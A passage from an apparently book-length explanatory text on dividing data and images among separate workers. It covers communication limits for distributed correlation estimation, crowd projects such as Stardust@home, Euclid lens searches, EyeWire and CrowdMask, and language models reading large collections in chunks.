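The left worker's message puts A1 and A2 in one group. The middle worker's message adds B1 and B2 to that group and puts A3 and B3 in another. The right worker then reports that B2 and B3 are joined, which merges the two groups into one, so the figure is connected. If the right cap had joined the top bars instead, the right worker would have reported that B1 and B2 were joined. They were already in the same group, so A3 and B3 would have stayed a separate group and the coordinator would have answered "disconnected".

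In other drawings, the workers must also mention anything that lies entirely inside a tile, since a stray dot is enough to disconnect a figure. Their messages are longer than a score but much shorter than a copy of the tile. A tile of 100 by 100 pixels has 396 edge pixels, so at most 198 separate lines can cross its edge. Marking the black edge pixels takes 396 bits, and giving each line an 8-bit group number takes at most another 1,584. The total is just under 2,000 bits, compared with 10,000 for the whole black-and-white tile, and a simple drawing needs far fewer. One person can also merge two neighbouring tiles and describe only the outer border of the pair. Nobody then has to read all the messages, although the descriptions get longer as the tiles get bigger.

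Each worker describes the borders of one tile, and these descriptions give the coordinator all she needs to determine whether the figure is connected. The workers don't judge this themselves, because a verdict on a single tile would be worthless.

This method is much less tolerant of errors than a vote. In Parikh's experiment, one wrong label among 36 blocks would usually have made little difference. With this method, one worker who overlooks a gap can make a disconnected figure appear connected, which is a serious problem for crowds who trace neurons through many tiles. The method also needs a merging rule. Such a rule is easy to write for connectedness, which has an exact definition, but we have no comparable definition of a cat.

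### A table cut by rows or by columns

Splitting a table of numbers between workers can be harmless in one direction and very harmful in the other. Suppose a table has a row for each patient and two columns of blood measurements, $x$ and $y$. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each column have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation $\rho$ is then the average of $xy$.

If the designer cuts the table by rows, each worker has both measurements for some of the patients. She multiplies $x$ by $y$ in each row and sends the sum of the products. The coordinator adds these sums and divides by the total number of rows, $N$:

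$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{workers } j}\;\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{rows of } j}x_i\,y_i$$

This is exactly what she would have calculated from the whole table. If she didn't know the averages and variances, the workers could also send their sums of $x$, $y$, $x^2$ and $y^2$.

Any one worker may still have very little evidence. With 100 rows and a correlation of 0.1, the sum of the products averages 10, with a standard deviation of about 10, so it is often close to zero or negative. Across a hundred such workers, the total averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 100, and the correlation becomes obvious.

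If the designer cuts the table by columns, one worker has all the $x$ values and another has all the $y$ values, and each sees ordinary noise. Nothing about a single column, including its average and spread, depends on the correlation, so no summary of one column helps the coordinator. The workers have to send actual values and keep them in order, because shuffling one column would make the correlation disappear.

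Sometimes a table is split by column without anyone having chosen to split it. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Sparse Covariance Estimation in the Vertical-Split Distributed Model* (Tan and Han, 2026) gives the examples of patients whose genetic data and clinical outcomes are at different institutions, and customers whose bank has their transactions while a credit bureau has their repayment records.

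The number of values they need depends on the strength of the correlation. When the correlation is weak, an estimate from $n$ rows has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. For the true correlation to be three standard deviations from zero, the coordinator needs

$$n\approx\frac{9}{\rho^2}$$

That is 900 rows for a correlation of 0.1 and 90,000 rows for 0.01.

Clever coding doesn't help much. Hadar, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Communication Complexity of Estimating Correlations*, worked out the best that two people can do if each has one column of unlimited length and they exchange $k$ bits. The average squared error, for whichever correlation is hardest to estimate, can't be much lower than

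$$\frac{1}{2k\ln2}\approx\frac{0.72}{k}$$

If the columns contain only 1 and −1, sending $k$ values gives an error of up to $1/k$, so the ideal method saves little more than a quarter of the bits. Talking back and forth doesn't improve on this limit.

To reach the limit with normally distributed data, one person searches $2^k$ rows for her largest value and sends only its row number, which takes $k$ bits. The other looks up her own value in that row. The largest of $2^k$ such values is about $\sqrt{2k\ln2}$, and the value in the other column averages $\rho$ times as much, so dividing the second person's value by $\sqrt{2k\ln2}$ gives an estimate of $\rho$. But 20 bits require about a million rows, and each additional bit doubles that number.

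Letting two parties talk to each other becomes valuable when one has many more columns than the other. Rahmani, Yassaee and Aref (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Distributed Covariance Matrix Estimation*, considered two parties with $d_1$ and $d_2$ columns, $d$ in total. A covariance is a correlation that hasn't been adjusted for the spread of the two columns. To estimate the covariances to within $\varepsilon$, the parties need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ bits if each sends the coordinator one message without hearing from the other. If they can talk to each other, about $d_1d_2/\varepsilon^2$ bits are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors.

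When one party holds 1 column and the other holds 999, letting them talk to each other reduces communication about a thousandfold, which an earlier published result had claimed was impossible. The owner of the single column can send it to the other party, who compares it with all 999 of hers. If they couldn't talk, she would have to describe all her columns to the coordinator.

The number of bits needed also falls if only a few pairs of columns are correlated. Tan and Han studied a method in which the coordinator roughly estimates each covariance between the two parties' columns and sets the small estimates to zero. With 1,000 columns on each side, there are a million pairs. If only one of them is correlated, a factor of a million in the number of bits shrinks to roughly 20 for the same total error, again ignoring smaller factors. The number of bits still grows as one over the square of the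 error.

### When nobody knows which columns to compare

Splitting a table by rows loses nothing if the workers know which two columns matter. If they don't, each worker may have to send a sum for every pair of columns, and a table with 1,000 columns has 499,500 pairs. Dagan and Shamir (2018), in *Detecting Correlations with Little Memory and Communication*, asked whether less communication would be enough. In their set-up, each worker has $n$ complete rows of $d$ columns, and exactly one pair of columns is correlated. The workers can exchange any number of messages, and only the total number of bits counts.

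The obvious method is to divide the pairs among the machines. Checking one pair takes about $1/\rho^2$ rows, so it needs sums from about $1/(n\rho^2)$ machines. There are about $d^2$ pairs, which gives a total of roughly

$$\frac{d^2}{n\rho^2}\ \text{bits}$$

Dagan and Shamir proved that when the correlation is weak enough, no protocol can do better by more than logarithmic factors. This is because evidence about one pair of columns gives almost no information about the others, so the machines in effect have to solve a separate problem for each pair.

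They proved a similar limit for a single program that reads the rows in order. The product of the number of rows, the number of passes over them and the program's memory in bits must be at least about $d^2/\rho^2$. A program that can store only one running total can check columns 1 and 2, then columns 1 and 3, and so on, but each pair requires a new batch of rows or another pass through the old ones.

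"Weak enough" is a severe condition, however. For normally distributed data, the proof requires each machine to have at least about $d^6$ rows and the correlation to be below about $1/\sqrt n$. With 1,000 columns, that means at least about $10^{18}$ rows per machine and a correlation below about one billionth.

Dagan and Shamir point out that some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because the machines could send about $1/\rho^2$ complete rows. If the table contains only 1 and −1, this takes $d/\rho^2$ bits. With 1,000 columns, a correlation of 0.01 and 100 rows per machine, the rows take about 10 million bits, while the sums for all the pairs take about 100 million. The theorem shows that the number of bits needed can grow with the square of the number of columns, but not that it does so for tables anyone is likely to have.

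A newer result covers stronger patterns. Garg, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures*, note that Dagan and Shamir's limit on memory applies only if the correlation shrinks rapidly as the table gets wider. They proved a limit that also holds when the strength of the pattern stays the same, and when a group of $\ell$ columns varies together instead of just two. A program that reads the rows once then needs

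$$\text{memory in bits}\times\text{rows}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{d^{0.99}}{\ell}$$

This limit grows more slowly with the number of columns than Dagan and Shamir's, but it applies to patterns that a program with plenty of memory could find easily. Suppose ten columns out of a million vary together. Constant factors aside, a program that can remember only a few dozen bits needs thousands of rows, while one that can store every row needs only tens.

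### A pattern that needs every column

Some patterns don't show up even in pairs of columns. Take a table in which these four rows are equally common:

| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each column looks like a series of coin tosses, and so does any pair of columns, because all four combinations of 1 and −1 occur equally often. But the product $xyz$ is 1 in every row, so any two columns determine the third. This is called a parity pattern because the product is 1 whenever the number of −1s in the row is even.

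The same construction works with ten columns, and then any nine of them look random. If ten workers had one column each, nine of them could pool all their data and find no pattern. Dagan and Shamir use a weaker version, in which the product of the chosen columns is 1 with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and the product of any other set of columns averages zero.

If the ten workers know that their columns belong together, they can check for a perfect parity pattern with very short messages. They agree on 20 rows, and the first worker sends her 20 values to the second, who multiplies them by her own values and passes on the products. Each worker in turn does the same. If the pattern is there, the last worker ends up with twenty 1s, which would happen by chance only about once in a million times. Every message looks random, so none of the other workers can tell whether there is a pattern.

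Minsky and Papert had found the same contrast in pictures. A weighted sum of tests, compared with a single threshold, can determine whether the number of black pixels is odd only if at least one test depends on every pixel. A program that reads the pixels one by one only has to store whether the count so far is odd or even.

Finding the columns is much harder than checking them. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten columns out of 100. Dagan and Shamir proved that when $\rho$ is extremely small, the number of bits grows almost in proportion to the number of candidate sets, so in general the machines can't do much better than by testing each set separately.

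A perfect pattern is easier to find, because someone with a little over 100 complete rows can identify the columns by solving a system of linear equations. Storing those rows takes about 10,000 bits, the square of the number of columns. Dagan and Shamir describe earlier proofs that a program reading the rows only once needs either about that much memory or a number of rows that grows exponentially with the number of columns.

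### The cost of one-bit messages

In all these examples, the hard part is deciding what the messages should contain. When each fragment has a little evidence of its own, simple scores are enough, but workers can still lose much of the evidence if they shorten the scores.

Suppose each worker takes one measurement with normally distributed noise, and the pattern, if present, raises every measurement by a small fraction of a standard deviation. A worker who sends the measurement itself loses nothing. If she may only answer yes or no, she picks a threshold $t$, in standard deviations above the usual average, and answers "yes" when her measurement exceeds it. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, give a formula for the share of the information that such an answer keeps:

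$$\eta(t)=\frac{\varphi(t)^2}{\Phi(t)\,\bigl(1-\Phi(t)\bigr)}$$

Here $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the bell curve at the threshold and $\Phi(t)$ is the area under the curve to the left of the threshold. The height determines how many answers a small shift changes from "no" to "yes". The denominator is the variance of a yes-or-no answer, which measures how much the answers vary by chance.

With the threshold in the middle, $\varphi(0)^2$ is $1/(2\pi)$ and the denominator is $1/4$, so the share is $2/\pi$, or about 64 per cent. That is a small price for reducing a whole measurement to one bit. It means that about 1,570 workers who answer yes or no can do as well as 1,000 who send full measurements. Higher thresholds are much worse:

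| Threshold (standard deviations) | "Yes" answers without the pattern (per cent) | Information kept (per cent) | Workers needed to match 1,000 full measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 64 | 1,570 |
| 1 | 16 | 44 | 2,280 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 13 | 7,630 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 68,600 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 1.8 million |

People asked to raise the alarm tend to use a high threshold because they don't want to bother anyone for nothing. Radiologists in community practice flag about 11 per cent of healthy women, which corresponds to a threshold of about 1.2. If they judged healthy-looking patches just as strictly, their answers would keep only about 36 per cent of the faint evidence in those patches. A coordinator adding up weak evidence should therefore ask each worker whether her patch looks more suspicious than average, rather than whether it looks like cancer.

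This advice assumes that the workers know what is average. Kipnis and Duchi studied the harder problem of estimating an average that nobody knows in advance. The best threshold is then the value the group is trying to find, and they proved that no fixed set of yes-or-no questions keeps $2/\pi$ of the information for every possible value. One round of feedback solves the problem. A few workers answer first, the coordinator makes a rough estimate, and the rest use it as their threshold. Some information is still lost because each worker shortens her message alone. If the workers could average their measurements before sending anything, the same total number of bits would lose almost no information, because a few bits can describe a single average very precisely.

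The losses multiply when the pattern is a correlation between two columns. If two workers with normally distributed columns send only whether each value is above or below average, the coordinator keeps about 41 per cent, or $(2/\pi)^2$, of the information about a weak correlation. She then needs about 2,200 rows instead of 900 to detect a correlation of 0.1.

A high threshold works best when the evidence is strong but rare. Suppose a slide is divided into 10,000 tiles, and one contains a tumour that raises its score by six standard deviations. With the threshold at the average healthy score, about 5,000 healthy tiles would produce a "yes", give or take 50, so one more from the tumour would not be noticeable. With the threshold four standard deviations higher, healthy tiles would cause a false alarm on only about one slide in four, and the tumour would still be detected 98 per cent of the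 time.

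## Crowds that search and trace large images tile by tile

Separate workers can search a huge image for something rare if it fits inside one tile. Each worker judges her own tile and needs to tell the coordinator only if it looks promising. Volunteers have searched for dust, wreckage and distant galaxies in this way. Others trace nerve cells, which is harder because each cell runs through many tiles and a mistake in one tile can spoil the whole shape.

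### Dust tracks and planted images

NASA's Stardust spacecraft carried a tray of aerogel, a transparent solid that is mostly empty space, to catch dust from outside the solar system. The tray came back to Earth in 2006. A grain of this dust leaves a track a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, which could be anywhere in about 1,000 square centimetres of aerogel. Scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, photographed the aerogel at many depths and set up Stardust@home, a website where volunteers look for tracks. A volunteer sees one small area at a time, focuses up and down through it as if using a microscope, and clicks on anything that looks like a track.

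More than 30,000 volunteers carried out over 90 million searches of about a million fields, or about 90 per field, according to *Stardust Interstellar Preliminary Examination I* (2014). They found 69 tracks in roughly 250 square centimetres of aerogel. The Planetary Society's *Stardust@home Finds Some Stardust* (2014) reports 130 confirmed tracks, perhaps because it covers more of the collector. Few of these tracks came from interstellar dust. ScienceBlog reports that scientists and volunteers identified seven grains that probably came from outside the solar system, three in the aerogel and four that had hit the foil around it.

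The website mixed in test images at random, some with a known track and some without. These showed how often each volunteer found a real track and how often she reported one that wasn't there. Individual volunteers found more than 60 per cent of the test tracks wider than 2.5 micrometres. If 30 such volunteers search a field and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they all miss the track is $0.4^{30}$, or about one in a trillion.

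In practice, the volunteers' mistakes weren't independent, because they had all learned from the same misleading test images. The scientists had expected the dust to arrive at very high speed and made the test images to match. The real tracks came from slower impacts and looked quite different, so volunteers were worse at finding them than their test scores suggested. Adding more volunteers couldn't have fixed this, but the volunteers improved dramatically once the project added test images of slow impacts.

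The search for Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in March 2014, used a similar division of labour. The satellite company DigitalGlobe put pictures of the sea on its website Tomnod, and about 8 million people looked through them tile by tile, marking possible wreckage, rafts and oil slicks. A program picked out places that several people had marked, and analysts examined those but didn't find the aircraft. The first pictures showed the sea between Malaysia and Vietnam, where air traffic controllers had lost contact with it, but analysis of satellite signals later pointed to the southern Indian Ocean.

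Agreement between volunteers cannot make up for searching the wrong sea. Even if they search the right one and find nothing, we can conclude little unless we know how often they notice wreckage when it is there.

### Sixty-eight million pictures of galaxies

A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose mass bends the light of another galaxy far behind it, so that the distant one appears as arcs or a ring. Fewer than one galaxy in a thousand is a lens. Lines, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A*, describe the largest search for lenses so far, in images from the Euclid space telescope. Each object had its own small picture, about 100 pixels wide, and three kinds of judge took turns:

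| Stage | Judges | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 5 neural networks | 68 million |
| Volunteers | 6,975 people | 270,000 |
| Experts | 67 people | about 27,000 |

The volunteers received the 220,000 objects that the networks rated most promising and 50,000 chosen at random. On average, about ten experts graded each candidate that reached them. They called 6,073 sure lenses, 8,999 probable, 9,010 possible and 2,580 definitely not lenses.

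Searching in stages saves a lot of work, but each stage can throw away lenses that earlier stages found. To limit this, the organisers sent the objects with the highest scores straight to the experts. They also used the 50,000 random objects to help estimate the losses. Volunteers and experts found five sure lenses among these, all of which the networks had ranked highly. Lines and colleagues estimate that the search found 81 per cent of the sure lenses that experts would have identified by looking at all 68 million objects, but only 43 per cent of the sure and probable lenses together. Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) give lower figures of 73 and 34 per cent in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*. All these estimates are uncertain because they depend on so few lenses from the random sample.

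The experts' time was the main constraint. They could look at only 0.04 per cent of the objects. Lines and colleagues estimate that the search missed more sure and probable lenses than there were non-lenses among the objects the experts graded, so even perfect networks and volunteers would have had to leave out some good candidates. Lines and colleagues expect that later searches will have to automate the final grading too.

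They also checked 303 lenses that other surveys had found and that looked certain in Euclid's images. The search recovered 290 of them. Volunteers had rejected eight of the 13 it missed, and the networks had rejected four. Two of those four didn't fit completely inside their pictures, so the networks had to classify them from incomplete arcs or rings.

### How a vote gets its weight

The Euclid volunteers worked on a website called Space Warps, which also shows people simulated lenses and known non-lenses. Suppose a volunteer has seen $N$ test images of one kind and called $k$ of them lenses. Space Warps then estimates how likely she is to call another image of that kind a lens:

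$$P(\text{says “lens”}\mid\text{kind})\approx\frac{1+k}{2+N}$$

A volunteer who has seen no test images gets a probability of one half of saying "lens" for both lenses and non-lenses, so her vote changes nothing. A volunteer who has said "lens" for 17 of 18 test lenses and 1 of 18 test non-lenses gets probabilities of 18/20 and 2/20. Her "lens" vote multiplies the odds that the object is a lens by nine, and her "not a lens" vote divides them by nine.

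Every object starts with a probability of 1 in 2,000 of being a lens. Three "lens" votes from volunteers like her raise it to 27 per cent, four to 77 per cent and five to 97 per cent. The calculation uses the additive rule from the introduction, adding a log likelihood ratio for each vote. Votes from people who answer at random get a weight near zero. Votes from people who are reliably wrong get a negative weight, which makes them useful too. An object leaves the queue after 25 votes, or after six if its probability has fallen below 1 in 100,000.

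However, the resulting score isn't a true probability. To go straight from the first round of voting to the experts, an object needed a score equivalent to about one mistake in 750 million. In earlier searches, only 50 to 85 per cent of objects above that threshold had turned out to be sure or probable lenses. One reason is that volunteers' weights are based on simulated lenses and easily recognised non-lenses. Another is that the formula counts each vote as new evidence, although volunteers' mistakes have common causes. For example, a faint ring galaxy can look like a lens to everyone. The score is still useful for ranking objects, which is how Holloway and colleagues used it.

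Experts aren't a perfect standard either. Some are consistently more optimistic than others, so the organisers adjusted their grades by comparing each expert with the rest. In *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science*, Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 769 volunteers to grade candidates from a smaller Euclid search, in which researchers had identified 497 good ones. They found one researcher's judgement was worth only about 1.9 volunteers' in this kind of grading. But they measured both groups against the researchers' consensus, which can't reveal mistakes that most researchers share.

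### Finding what nobody asked for

Galaxy Zoo, which began in 2007, asked volunteers to sort galaxies by shape, mainly into spirals and ellipticals. A Dutch schoolteacher, Hanny van Arkel, noticed a strange blue smudge next to one galaxy and asked about it on the project's forum. It turned out to be a huge cloud of gas lit by radiation from the centre of that galaxy. Other volunteers began collecting pictures of small, round, green objects, which they called "peas". Astronomers later found that these were compact galaxies forming stars very quickly.

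Nobody had told the volunteers to look for the smudge or the peas. But they could see everything in the picture, not just the features that mattered for the question, and after sorting hundreds of galaxies they had a good sense of what was normal. They also had somewhere to report what they saw. If they could only have clicked on "spiral" or "elliptical", the astronomers would have learned nothing about the smudge from van Arkel's answer. To recognise the peas as a class of objects, volunteers had to compare pictures, because a single green dot might not have interested anyone.

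The Euclid search also found an unexpected group of rings with no visible galaxy in the middle. These probably got through because they looked like lenses, and the search was less suited to objects that didn't. The networks were best at recognising long arcs, and Lines and colleagues plan a separate search for lensed quasars, which can look like a few bright points. A stranger object might have received low scores from all five networks and reached volunteers only if it was among the 50,000 random pictures.

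Two of the five networks started from a model trained on Galaxy Zoo volunteers' answers to the official questions, but not on their forum posts. So the volunteers helped to train programs that now search millions of pictures no person will ever see.

### Following a neuron from cube to cube

In 2012, Sebastian Seung's laboratory launched EyeWire, an online game in which players trace neurons through a mouse's retina. An electron microscope had photographed the tissue in very thin layers, which together form a three-dimensional image. EyeWire divides this image into cubes 256 pixels wide. Each cube is a few micrometres across, while a neuron's branches can spread over hundreds of micrometres.

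A program first splits each cube into small pieces, each of which probably belongs to a single cell. A player starts with one coloured piece of a branch, scrolls through the layers and adds the pieces that continue it. Several players work on the same cube without seeing each other's answers. The game combines their answers by a vote on each piece, giving more weight to accurate players.

Neighbouring cubes overlap, so when the branch that players have agreed on reaches the side of a cube, part of it also lies in the next one. That part becomes the starting piece for the next group of players, who need no information about the rest of the cell. The starting pieces are much like the border reports used to tell whether a drawing is connected, but the overlap makes them more reliable. If two thin branches run side by side, a player who knew only where they crossed the border could easily confuse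 them, but with a shared strip of image she can see which one to follow.

Even a low error rate can ruin the tracing of a whole cell. If a neuron passes through 100 cubes and players trace it correctly through each one 99 per cent of the time, the chance that the whole path is right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, they would need about 99.9 per cent accuracy in each cube. Straying into a neighbouring cell can do much more damage than stopping too early, because it may attach the whole neighbour to the neuron, while stopping early loses only the rest of one branch.

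EyeWire lets experienced players look at the whole cell and correct other people's cubes. A branch that ends abruptly or a cell with two bodies is easy to notice in the whole cell, although each cube may look reasonable. More than 100,000 people had registered by 2014, when Seung's group published results based on the players' tracings.

FlyWire, a later project from Princeton University, relies much more on programs. Its images show a fruit fly's complete brain in about 7,000 slices. A neural network first traced all the cells, and people then looked for places where it had wrongly joined two cells or split one. These proofreaders could see a neuron's full shape and move anywhere in the image, so they weren't isolated in the way EyeWire's ordinary players are.

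The computer still had to process the brain in blocks. FlyWire stores the connections between pieces within each block and separately records which pieces continue across the borders between blocks. Larger blocks contain the combined results for smaller ones, much like the groups of tiles in the previous section. When a proofreader cuts or joins a cell, the system updates only the affected blocks and the larger ones containing them. Everybody can then see the corrected neuron without waiting for the program to trace the brain again.

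The finished map has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. The team estimated in *Nature* in 2024 that proofreading took 33 person-years, or a little under half an hour per neuron if a person-year is 2,000 hours. When proofreaders rechecked more than 800 finished neurons, the new versions agreed with the old ones on about 99 per cent of the volume. That figure may overstate the map's accuracy, because the thinnest branches contain little of a cell's volume but many of its connections.

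A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Proofreading them all at the same rate would take about 17,000 person-years, and many are far longer than a fly's neurons, so researchers are trying to automate the corrections too. In 2025, a group led by Google researchers described PATHFINDER, a program that tries different ways to join the pieces and picks those that would make a plausible neuron. It made far fewer errors than earlier programs when tracing the long fibres of neurons in a mouse's cortex. Like EyeWire's experienced players, it can use the shape of a large part of the cell to correct decisions that looked reasonable close up.

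### Hiding a face without seeing it

In *CrowdMask*, Kaur, Gordon and colleagues systematically tested how large a fragment should be, which none of the projects above did. They wanted strangers to remove private content from photographs without any of them seeing it. Blind people, for example, sometimes send a photograph to an online service and ask what it shows, without knowing that a credit card or someone's face is visible. In a collection of 47,005 such pictures, 7.4 per cent contained personal information.

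A worker should see enough to recognise that something is a face, but not enough to recognise whose face it is. Kaur and colleagues first showed paid online workers pieces of one face and one credit card. Each figure is the percentage of ten workers who recognised the kind of object:

| Part shown | Credit card | Face |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 100 | 100 |
| One fifth | 80 | 100 |
| One tenth | 70 | 40 |

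They also asked people to pick out the person they had seen from a line-up of six. About 60 per cent succeeded after seeing the whole face, but only 13 per cent after seeing a third of the picture and 7.9 per cent after seeing a sixteenth. Random guessing would give 17 per cent, so people seem to have learned nothing useful about the person's identity from the pieces.

No single segment size works for every photograph, because the sizes of the faces and cards aren't known in advance. Kaur and colleagues therefore used what they call a pyramid workflow. Workers first see the picture in 16 small segments and say whether each contains anything private. The system covers the segments they flag, then shows other workers the picture in six larger segments, and finally in three. A name tag can be covered in the first round, before anyone sees a segment large enough to contain the face above it.

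In the main test, three workers judged each segment of four pictures, and the system covered a segment if at least half of them flagged it. Using all three segment sizes, it covered 94.8 per cent of the private segments, compared with 62.0 per cent using only the 16 small ones. Some of this difference may come from the instructions, since the results for the small segments seem to include runs with less effective ones. The larger segments also give workers more chances to flag something and add bigger masks, so only 38.2 per cent of what the system covered with all three sizes was private, compared with 46.2 per cent for the small segments alone. That trade-off is reasonable if missing a face is worse than hiding a piece of wall. Most people could still answer simple questions about the covered pictures.

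The experiments involved 4,134 workers. Kaur and colleagues put the cost at $3.25 per picture, but 25 segments at their average price of 15 cents would cost $3.75. With three workers per segment, as in the test, each picture would cost about $11.

Kaur and colleagues found that people could look at fewer segments if workers also guessed what was in the neighbouring segments, which they couldn't see. Workers can do this because they know how bodies and rooms usually look. Someone who sees a pair of shoulders, for example, can be fairly confident that there is a face above them. On ten specially chosen pictures, workers' guesses identified 92.5 per cent of the private segments, and nearly all the segments they flagged were private. Kaur and colleagues estimate that the system could skip about 17 per cent of segments while remaining 90 per cent accurate.

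### Counting heads that lie across a border

Counting seems ideal for separate workers, since the coordinator only has to add up their counts. Splitting the picture can also give a more accurate total than having one person count everything in it. Das Sarma, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *Surpassing Humans and Computers with JELLYBEAN*, found that people make few mistakes with up to about 20 objects but were off by about five on average with 75.

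In their method, workers first count the objects in the whole picture. If there are more than 20, workers say so, and the system cuts the picture in half for them to count each half separately. It keeps cutting until every part has a count of 20 or less. Five workers answer each question, and the system takes the median of their answers. A photograph with 80 people spread evenly across it takes seven questions, covering the whole picture, two halves and four quarters. At two cents per answer, the 35 answers cost 70 cents.

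Das Sarma and colleagues tried this on 12 photographs of crowds, with between 41 and 209 people in each. Average accuracy was 92.5 per cent, compared with 81.8 per cent when workers counted the whole photograph at once. Their method cost $1.17 per photograph. A face detector of the time found no faces in seven of the photographs.

A head that lies across a cut may be counted twice or not at all. Das Sarma and colleagues told workers to count a head only if most of it was inside their part, and showed them some of the surrounding picture to help them judge. This rule works well when a head is cut into two unequal pieces, but it can fail when the pieces are nearly equal, or when a head lies at a corner where four parts meet and none contains most of it. They suggest that workers could instead report complete and cut objects separately. The coordinator could then count each head that crosses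 one border as half a head on each side.

Another solution is to avoid cutting through objects. For 20 simulated microscope pictures, each showing 151 to 328 cells, a program found borders that ran between the cells and estimated how many cells were in each area. The system then grouped neighbouring areas into parts small enough for people to count. This gave the exact total for 17 of the 20 pictures, at an average cost of $1.60. Repeatedly halving the pictures cost $2.70 and gave totals that were off by more than five cells for 18 of them. The program on its own got nine totals exactly right.

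These borders came from a program that had already roughly located the cells. Das Sarma and colleagues had no such program for the crowd photographs, so they had to use straight cuts.

### Questions about depth and surface direction

In *Micro Perceptual Human Computation for Visual Tasks*, Gingold, Shamir and Cohen-Or (2011) used people to work out the three-dimensional shape of a scene from one photograph. They divided the job into "micro-tasks", questions that people can answer in a few seconds without training. In a 2012 talk about the work, Gingold and colleagues said the designer should look for the minimum information people must provide and let a computer do the rest.

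To find depth, a program divides the photograph into patches that follow visible edges. Workers see two neighbouring patches highlighted and say whether depth changes suddenly between them and, if so, which patch is farther away. The program then looks for the depth map that best fits all the answers. Contradictory answers, such as A being behind B, B behind C and C behind A, distort the map but don't ruin it. Neuron tracing doesn't allow this kind of compromise, because two pieces either belong to the same cell or don't.

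To estimate surface direction, workers turn a picture of a drawing pin until it seems to stick straight out of the surface at a marked point. Each result uses six answers from three workers. The program averages the largest group of similar answers and uses the averaged directions to reconstruct the surface. If neighbouring directions differ sharply, it can have workers judge more points in between.

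Many of the workers were careless or confused. Gingold and colleagues considered 35 per cent of those who answered depth questions and 42 per cent of those who turned the pins completely unreliable. The researchers therefore asked every question twice and mixed in test questions with known answers, like the planted tracks in Stardust@home. The test questions came from the same photograph, so workers couldn't tell them from the real ones.

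Workers' answers averaged 87 per cent correct on a photograph of billiard balls with known depth jumps. Keeping only batches in which workers got at least three-quarters of the test questions right raised this to 94 per cent. Checking whether people gave the same answer twice helped much less, since a careless worker can be consistently wrong. Requiring perfect scores on both checks raised accuracy to 97 per cent but discarded 57 per cent of the batches. A majority vote among three workers who had passed the easier checks was about as accurate, but more expensive. Gingold and colleagues didn't measure accuracy for surface direction in the same way, and mainly compared the reconstructions by eye with those of automatic programs.

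A depth map cost between $6 and $17 per picture, and a map of surface directions between $5 and $11. With enough workers available, either could have taken about three minutes. In practice, they took between three and 15 hours, most of it spent waiting for people to accept the work.

The wording of the question made a large difference. When Gingold and colleagues asked how far away a single patch was, the map was noisy and blurred the edges between objects, because people are poor at judging absolute distance in a photograph. Asking how large the gap was between two patches gave better results. Asking only whether there was a jump between them worked best, because people could actually see that.

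Dividing the billiards photograph into 30, 60, 90 or 120 patches made no significant difference to accuracy. But this was a single picture, and Gingold and colleagues made the patches follow the edges of objects at every size, so none cut through a ball. Workers also saw the highlighted patches within the photograph, so they could use the surroundings. Smaller patches mainly raised the cost, because there were more pairs to ask about.

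## Language models that look for patterns in collections read in chunks

A company may have a million customer messages, far more than a language model can read at once. A model's context window holds a fixed number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual solution is to split the collection into chunks, give each chunk to a separate copy of the model, and have a program or another model combine the copies' notes. Each copy is a worker that receives only its instructions and its own chunk. Splitting can help even when the whole collection would fit, because models make more mistakes as their input gets longer.

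Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, trained a small model to divide documents this way, with no copy of the model holding more than 8,000 tokens. Because a cut can fall in the middle of a record, each copy is responsible for the records that start in its chunk and keeps reading, 200 tokens at a time, until the last one is complete.

Deciding what the notes should contain is harder. One of Sandlund's training questions is how many sections of a document have more sentences with a proper noun than without one. A worker whose chunk ends halfway through a section can't answer that, so it has to send both tallies for each section, and the coordinator has to add them up before comparing them. The coordinator must work out which tallies it needs before anyone starts reading.

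Reading a collection in chunks is easy if the task is to find one item that fits a description, because most workers have nothing to report. Counting how often something occurs is harder, because every worker must judge every record in its chunk. If nobody has named the pattern in advance, the coordinator has no description to give the workers.

### Finding one item

RULER, a standard test of long inputs, includes questions about a phrase or number hidden in a large amount of unrelated text. Sandlund's model answered all 40 of these at every length from 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. But these questions hardly require splitting the text, since *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports that the best models can reliably find such items in a single reading of more than a million tokens.

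The model did much worse when it had to find the most common words in a long list. Its score fell from 1.00 at 10,000 tokens to 0.18 at 320,000. Sandlund attributes the drop to a method of combining notes that loses information. For example, if workers report only the most frequent words in their own chunks, a word that is slightly more common than average in every chunk may never be reported.

### Many small judgements

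*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of questions that depend on nearly every record. Its synthetic half uses ten existing collections of short texts, such as spam messages, news headlines and film reviews. The texts in each collection fall into two to ten categories, and the model has to work out which category each text belongs to. The benchmark adds a date and a user number to each text and joins the texts into inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Some questions are about which category is most common or how many texts a category contains. Others are about particular users or changes over time.

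Bertsch and colleagues wanted the individual judgements to be easy, so they removed any text that two fairly weak models both misclassified. Most answers must match exactly. If the true count is $y$ and the model says $\hat y$, it scores

$$0.75^{|y-\hat y|}$$

An answer that is off by one therefore gets 0.75, and one that is off by ten gets about 0.06. This rule is harsh for long inputs. If a worker classifies 1,000 texts, half of them spam, and is right 99 per cent of the time, its mistakes in the two directions partly cancel. Its count is still off by about three on average, and its expected score is only about 0.56.

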